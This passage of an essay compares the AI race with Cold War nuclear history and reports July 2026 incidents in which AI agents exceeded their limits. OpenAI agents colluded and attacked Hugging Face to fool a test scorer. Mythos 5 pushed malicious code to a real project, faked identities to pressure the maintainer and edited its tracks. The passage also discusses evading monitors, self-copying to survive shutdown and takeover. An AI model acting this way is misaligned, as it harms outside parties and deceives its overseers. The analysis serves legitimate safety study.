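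The Soviet Union came closest to automatic retaliation with Perimeter, a command system that entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a response, and the new Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, described it as a sequence:

1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on.
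2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using signs such as flashes, ground tremors and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, it went no further.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers went ahead, they fired command rockets that would cross the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

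According to Yarynich, the Soviet military had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. He also thought that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait. That is plausible, but the officers in the bunker would have had much less information than Petrov had. If the sensors had detected explosions and the communication lines had gone silent, the officers would have found few reasons to refuse. Still, even a fully automatic Perimeter would have had almost no agency. It would have followed a sequence written by its designers, who could have worked out in advance every condition under which it would fire.

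No nuclear power is known to have removed people from the launch decision since then. A study quoted in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) found that nuclear command has for decades combined "automation but not autonomy". A US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. The commentary puts more weight on self-interest, arguing that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away the most important decision they will ever make. It also argues that armed forces would gain little from autonomy here, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance.

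Few generals would have wanted a warhead with more agency, but AI companies compete to build agents with more of it. Customers pay for an agent because it can work for hours without asking, and every step that a person has to approve slows it down. A race therefore increases agency, the property that makes AI harder to control than a bomb.

### Launch authority and release

An American president can order a nuclear launch alone and from anywhere. An aide stays nearby with the equipment, and a card proves the president's identity. Gibbons finds the comparison with a chief executive's power to release an AI model useful because it draws attention to how much depends on single individuals. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with sole authority. Some other nuclear states require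 more than one person to agree to a launch.

A law could easily copy the nuclear remedy by requiring a second signature, perhaps a regulator's, before a company releases a powerful model. This would help against misuse by the public, but it would not have prevented either attack of July 2026, because both happened during tests.

Sole authority also depends on the forces waiting for the order. Critics of the American system worry that a president might order a launch unwisely, but they take for granted that the missiles won't launch without an order. With AI agents, a chief executive may have made no decision about the action that causes the harm, because the executive chose only to run a test and the agent chose the target.

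### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have so it could measure what the models could do.

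The agents exceeded the limits that OpenAI had set for them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the incident for the evaluation group METR, with help from Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their count, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated without permission, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

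The agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The investigators told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without doing the work, but reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack would not have improved their results.

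This is agency in the sense defined above. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the test. The agents derived from it the goal of deceiving the scorer, and from that the goal of getting into another company's systems. No one at OpenAI chose the last two goals.

One exchange shows that the agents had little chain of command. An agent noted in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Missile crews follow authentication procedures to prevent this, checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, however urgent it sounds.

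Some other agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part, and one group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset without consent. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop. They were therefore less united than "swarm", a word some of them used for themselves, suggests.

### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in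 nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the conduct had begun on 25 July.

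The maintainer was in something like Petrov's position, as one person whose judgement stood between a bad signal and its consequences. But the maintainer had to see through false evidence made to persuade him, while Petrov had to decide whether a sensor was wrong, and the sunlight on clouds that caused his false alarm could not adapt to him. UK AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which a more capable agent might defeat.

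Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated "personas", so it might have been mistaken about where it was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack in a simulation without internet access. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers stopped the original run just before the malicious submission and edited this summary, adding statements that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. For each edited version, they let the model carry on with the task in one set of trials and asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone in another.

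After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with 16 edits it kept attacking in every trial. Adding a section that told it in capital letters not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in three of 25 trials. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports similar results from Anthropic's own replays. When Anthropic restarted the run from a point midway through the attack or later, the model broke off unprompted only 2% of the time. In another experiment, where researchers supplied evidence that the targets were real, it broke off 5% of the time.

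Information that changed the model's answers did little to change its actions. The results do not show the model admitting that it would hurt someone and then doing so, because the questions and the continuations were separate trials. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", since the model's bad arguments all supported carrying on. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers could not establish whether this reasoning caused the attack or only accompanied it.

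They also built 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
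| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a smaller improvement in Anthropic's own simulations, where severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs to about 30% for Mythos 5.1. The two exercises measured different things, but an attack rate of 0.3% in one set of scenarios does not reliably predict how a model will behave in another.

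OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, which makes its 0% less reassuring. The 32% may overstate the danger, because GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet.

### How serious the incidents were

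Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons he came to favour a slower pace. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. Within six to 12 months of his September essay, he fears, such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He also thinks every leading company should act as if the incident had been its own. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

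There are good reasons to see the incidents as less serious. Both organisations had told their models to break into computer systems and had switched off protections that are present in the models ordinary users get. The tasks were sometimes close to impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although the agent also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software of its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

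Incidents of this kind also appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, an evaluation partner's exercise had falsely described the environment to the model as a simulation without internet access.

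That ratio understates the risk, though, because most of those transcripts gave the models no opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic's first search provides a better comparison. It covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where the model might have had internet access, and it found three of the four incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents. If ordinary safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, as they could in OpenAI's test, a million runs would produce about 0.2. The figures come from different companies and models, so the calculation illustrates only that a low rate per run can still matter when companies run agents many times.

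Amodei's extrapolation is also open to question. He assumes that the agents become more capable while their misalignment stays the same, but developers train against conduct like this once they have seen it, and the newer Anthropic models may be evidence that such training works. His description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" is hard to reconcile with the ones that refused. He also gives a date range for the internet takeover, but the passage includes no calculation to support it.

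By the definition used here, neither incident was a loss of control, because people could still stop the agents and did so once they noticed. Whether the agents were misaligned is less obvious. Their developers gave them their final goal, so one could call what they did excessive zeal. But no developer intended the intermediate goals that led to the attacks. A misaligned system with no grand purpose of its own could still do great harm in pursuit of a test score if it were capable enough and nobody stopped it.

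The agents' reduced safeguards are the best reason to expect less of this behavior in ordinary use. They are a much weaker reason to expect less of it during development, because developers remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, and have the most reason to do so with their strongest and least familiar models. A bomb with its lock removed still does not go off until someone fires it, whereas these agents went looking for targets once some of their restraints were removed. For the racing argument, the incidents are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but good evidence that the country ahead in AI may not fully control what it has built.

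### Whom deterrence can reach

Cold War deterrence worked on an adversary's leaders. American threats against the Soviet Union, for example, were directed at the people who controlled its missiles. Leaders had to value something that the other side could destroy, believe the threat, and be able to hold back their own forces. Locks and authentication procedures helped them hold back those forces.

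A threat of retaliation like the one used in nuclear deterrence might persuade Chinese or American leaders to be more careful with AI, but it could not restrain a system that had stopped obeying them. It is unclear what would. Developers could threaten to shut down or retrain a misaligned system, but that would deter it only if its goals gave it a reason to avoid the penalty. It would then also have a reason to hide its conduct, copy itself elsewhere or disable the people who might impose the penalty. Leaders on both sides of the Cold War had a comparable incentive to protect their missiles from attack, and the resulting second-strike capability made deterrence more stable. But if a misaligned AI system could reliably survive an attempt to shut it down, people would have lost control of it.

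Nobody threatened the agents of July 2026, so their conduct is not a direct test of how AI systems respond to threats. The closest thing to a penalty was a failing score. Agents that expected the scorer to reject their answers could have given up or reported that they were stuck, but many tried to deceive the scorer instead. Training had rewarded high scores, so this may be weak evidence of how an AI system would respond to other penalties. It does suggest that a system that expects to be punished if caught may put its effort into avoiding detection.

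Explicit orders had more effect. In the British replays, the instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 trials. But a system that stops when told to is still at least partly under control, and deterrence matters most against an adversary that does not take orders.

Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked. According to Forlini's chronology of the Hugging Face incident, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On the 17th, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until the 20th. For several days, neither the victim nor the developer knew where the attack had come from. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for a deliberate American attack, and Washington could have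 wrongly denied, in good faith, that it came from the United States.

Soviet and American leaders faced a version of this problem, since either might have mistaken an accident for an attack. But each government could count its own warheads and usually knew where they were. An AI developer needs comparable knowledge of what its agents are doing as they do it, even though the agents may try to conceal their actions. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that better monitoring can provide much of this knowledge. But monitoring takes time and computing power, which a developer in a close race has reason to use for making its next model more capable.

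## The American atomic monopoly of 1945–1949

Nuclear deterrence between two governments requires both to have the weapons. From the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had them. This lead in a powerful weapon was not enough to give it a decisive advantage. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, turned down the American plan for international control of atomic energy and built its own bomb.

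### How small the arsenal was

Part of the explanation is that the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives these totals:

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

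The Castle Bravo explosion of 1954 alone released more than three times the energy of the whole 1949 arsenal.

Even these totals overstate what the Air Force could have used at short notice. Early in 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, and nobody had put any of them together. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days. In 1948 the Strategic Air Command, which would have delivered the bombs, had only about 30 B-29 bombers modified to carry them. These planes could not fly from the United States to the main Soviet cities and back, so they needed bases in Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa.

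Few people in Washington knew how small the American stockpile was. In January 1946, military planners proposed dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the country had at most nine. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, complained that only a handful of officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

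Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that poor intelligence also made it very hard for the planners to choose what to bomb, and that the Soviet atomic plants were widely scattered. The planners knew where Moscow was, but destroying it would not necessarily have stopped the Soviet bomb programme.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. They gave the question to six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The war plan at the time, Trojan, assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. It called for 133 atomic bombs, more than two and a half times the entire 1948 stockpile. American bombers would drop them on 70 cities in about 30 days, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad.

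Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected the following results:

- The attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million. The 70 cities had 28 million inhabitants.
- Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most.
- Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would weaken later, as they ran out of fuel and equipment.
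- Most Soviet citizens would resent the United States more and become more willing to fight.

The officers concluded that the attack would not by itself "bring about capitulation" or seriously weaken the Soviet leaders' hold on the country. This is easy to believe, since the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany and still captured Berlin.

Their estimate of the damage was also generous, because they were under instructions to assume that every bomb reached its target. The Joint Chiefs had ordered a separate study of how many bombers would get through, and said they would revise the conclusions once they had it.

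Harmon's committee still called the bomb the only means of quickly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and urged the Joint Chiefs to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs were more optimistic. They thought so much destruction in so short a time would slow Soviet recovery, and they treated the predictions about morale as informed guesses. The Navy and the Air Force were then quarrelling over who should deliver atomic bombs, but the committee had two members each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, so its conclusions were not one service's case against another. The committee thought the monopoly would help the United States in a long war but would not let the country dictate terms.

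### Why the United States did not attack or threaten to

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist in the First World War, called on the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe quote an audience member who remembered him recommending an attack.

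As that listener recalled it, Russell argued that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that the two superpowers would sooner or later fight, and that a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse than one fought immediately. Like the Cold War choice, this argument involves accepting one disaster to reduce the risk of another. But it depends on the later war being close to certain, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without such a war.

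Even before it had an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union could deter an American attack by threatening to overrun countries that Americans wanted to protect. After demobilisation it still had about 175 divisions. The Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. A limited strike on the Soviet atomic plants would probably have led to a general war in which Soviet forces occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, but admit they have no firm source for these figures.

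Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought starting a war would violate American principles. Others hoped to contain Soviet expansion with alliances and economic aid. Few felt any urgency, since one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the monopoly was already over.

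It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. If the main one was the shortage of bombs, a country with a larger lead might have behaved differently. But the United States had 1,169 bombs by 1953 and still did not attack, although the Soviet Union then had few bombs and almost no way to deliver them to American cities. This suggests the danger to Europe and the objections to starting a war mattered a good deal.

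### What the monopoly may have achieved

The bomb may have protected Western Europe, where Soviet armies did not advance after 1945 despite their numbers. When Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948, the United States supplied them by air and sent B-29s to Britain, and Soviet fighters did not shoot down the transport planes. The B-29s in Britain could not carry atomic bombs, but Soviet leaders may not have been sure of that. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without driving the Western powers out. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) credits the bomb with giving the United States "unparalleled international influence" in these years.

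But Stalin may never have intended to invade. His country was exhausted, and American military leaders generally believed that he wanted to avoid a war. The bomb also did little to change what he was already doing. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first expected it to make the Soviet Union more accommodating, but by late 1945 he had found that it was not helping in negotiations and took up a plan for international control instead. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

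The two readings are partly compatible, because it is usually easier to deter a government from starting something than to make it stop. The monopoly may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but there is little sign that it forced the Soviet Union to give anything up.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly under certain conditions. The offer began with a March report by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their expert advisers, including Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors alone could not stop a government from cheating. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that no nation would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

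President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position to the United Nations. Baruch made the proposal stricter and left more of the industry in private hands. In his speech of 14 June, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a ban without enforcement would convince nobody. If the Authority alone could lawfully carry out dangerous work, any other plant that inspectors found doing it would be an unmistakable warning. He feared that a government could have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants. He therefore wanted punishment to be swift, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

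Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order:

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Agree to ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once the system of control and punishment is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
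| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, with the veto kept |

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would share some scientific information at once and more when countries ratified the treaty. It could go on making bombs until controls were in place, but the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and atomic facilities much earlier. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

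Inspection posed another danger to the Soviet Union. American planners were struggling to find the Soviet atomic plants, and a survey would have given them the locations to target. Baruch may not have intended this, but Soviet leaders had reason to worry about it.

The proposal to abolish the veto attracted more attention than it deserved. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it even if it vetoed action at the United Nations. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

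The Soviet position changed a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces this through Stalin's telegrams with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 29 October Molotov attacked Baruch's plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, but in November Stalin let him propose permanent inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

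This did not resolve the disagreement. On 30 December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

### Whether a fairer plan could have worked

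Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 work Hatz reviews, conclude that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in the leader's advantage. They contrast Baruch's failure with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. On this view, Baruch's mistake was to ask the weaker side to trust the stronger one first. Baruch himself had said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", and a country giving up its chance to build one also needed more than words.

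There is good evidence that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's. This recollection is late and it suited Gromyko, since he had carried out the refusal, but the crash programme supports it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the outcome. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality between the two countries' forces.

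The American government was not eager for a deal either. With Soviet troops in Europe and its own army shrinking, it refused to give up the bomb without reliable controls. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

If Stalin would have rejected every plan, the outcome does not show that Baruch's plan failed because it was unfair. Fairness could still matter, because a leader less determined than Stalin could reasonably have refused the same terms. Goodwill alone would not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, while a ban without them would have required the United States to trust a government it could not check.

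### The Soviet test and second-strike capability

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Most American intelligence officers and military planners were surprised, although two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had passed its secrets to Soviet intelligence. Soviet scientists also learned from the official American history of the bomb project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project, had supported the history's publication because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviets.

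The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb and expanding its stockpile from 170 weapons in 1949 to 18,638 in 1960. The Soviet Union stayed well behind. Its first few bombs did not give it second-strike capability, because American bombers might have destroyed them on the ground. For that, it needed weapons that could survive an attack and still reach their targets.

Suppose that a country has N such weapons and that an enemy's first strike destroys each with probability p. On average, N(1 − p) survive. If each weapon's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is p multiplied by itself N times, or pᴺ. For a country with 100 weapons, this gives:

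| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

An attacker with more warheads can aim several at each target. If one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a missile, two have a 91% chance and three about 97%. But extra warheads do not help against a weapon that the attacker cannot find. If ten of the defender's 100 weapons are on hidden submarines, those ten survive however large the attacker's arsenal is. The calculation also assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. A surprise attack that paralysed the enemy's command system might disable all the weapons at once, though the attacker could not test this beforehand.

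By the late 1960s, missiles in hardened silos and on submarines gave the Soviet Union a force that no American strike could reliably eliminate. After that, more American warheads added little, because the surviving Soviet weapons could still destroy American cities.

### The arsenals of 1962

Even before then, American superiority was hard to use. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Has 3,822 Nuclear Weapons* puts the American stockpile at 25,540 weapons in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Estimates for the Soviet Union are around 3,300, so the American arsenal was nearly eight times as large. Only a few dozen Soviet intercontinental missiles and perhaps 150 long-range bombers could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

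An American first strike might have destroyed most of that force. But no general could promise President Kennedy that a strike would destroy all of it, and a few hydrogen bombs on American cities would have killed millions. Hundreds of shorter-range Soviet missiles and bombers could also have hit America's allies in Europe. According to AI Frontiers, Kennedy put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

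Kennedy ended the crisis partly through concessions, promising not to invade Cuba and privately agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Some scholars credit the larger American arsenal with making the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw his missiles from the island. It may well have made him more cautious, but the United States also had a strong navy and air force close to Cuba, and either advantage could explain why he gave way. The nearly eightfold lead was not a decisive advantage, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate.

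### Coming second in the Cold War

The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and remained a superpower for another four decades. From about 1978 it had the larger stockpile, and by 1986 it had roughly 40,000 warheads to the United States' 23,000. The smaller American arsenal could still destroy the Soviet Union, so the United States did not come under Soviet domination.

The Cold War choice was about whether to keep nuclear weapons at all, whereas the racing argument treats a Chinese lead in AI as the counterpart of Soviet domination. A person could have thought deterrence worth its risks and still opposed building 25,000 warheads, since far fewer would have deterred an attack. At most, the precedent supports accepting some risk to keep an adequate deterrent, with much less support for accepting more risk to stay ahead.

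The monopoly also offers limited support for McMahan's claim that disarmament would not have made Soviet domination very likely. For four years the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, yet it did not submit to a rival that had them. But it had an enormous army, and the United States had at most 170 bombs and a public opposed to another war. A disarmed West facing thousands of Soviet warheads in 1980 would have been in a much weaker position.

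The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* argues that building the bomb first mattered greatly in the Second World War, when the country that had it could use it against an enemy without one, but that it is less clear that being first mattered much in the Cold War. The article quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence, so the United States would have trouble keeping a monopoly, as it did with the bomb.

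Being second in AI may nevertheless be more dangerous than being second in nuclear weapons. A small nuclear arsenal could deter a large one because a country that could already destroy its rival's cities gained little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value levels off in the same way. A sufficiently advanced system might even undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by helping its owner find submarines or disable the command of a rival's missiles. In the calculation above, that would push p towards 1 for the whole arsenal at once, and a country counting on its surviving weapons might have none it could use.

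## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the dispute over a decisive AI lead

Chris Brose, the defence executive whom Thiessen quotes, thinks a country behind in AI might never catch up, unlike one behind in missiles. The leader would use its AI to build better AI, while its rival would have worse tools for catching up.

For such a lead to become a decisive advantage, four things would have to happen:

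1. AI does much of the research that produces better AI.
2. The leader's research speeds up more than its rival's, so the gap widens.
3. The leader turns its better models into better weapons.
4. Those weapons defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent.

If any of these fails, the leader may be richer and better armed but still cannot impose its will on a rival with nuclear weapons.

### How far AI does AI research

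METR, the evaluation group, rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its original results, this length doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

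Research also takes judgement, which is harder to score. Newsroom America describes two attempts by METR to score it. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, although the newest models were borderline above METR's standard and those from a year earlier were clearly below it. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

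METR has separately investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

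Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders can more closely follow the experiment in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). It gave models eight new problems from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best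 human attempt as the standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

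The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period without accelerating, so the recent models mostly reached good answers sooner. Unlike much research, the problems also had quick feedback and answers that were easy to verify. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a published forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend continues and applies to research at the leading laboratories.

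Models did far worse when they had to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could match a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose models that had never seen the paper describing it and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the models' write-ups overstated their findings. The test covered only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed with others. But a country whose AI can only refine existing methods still depends on people to invent new ones.

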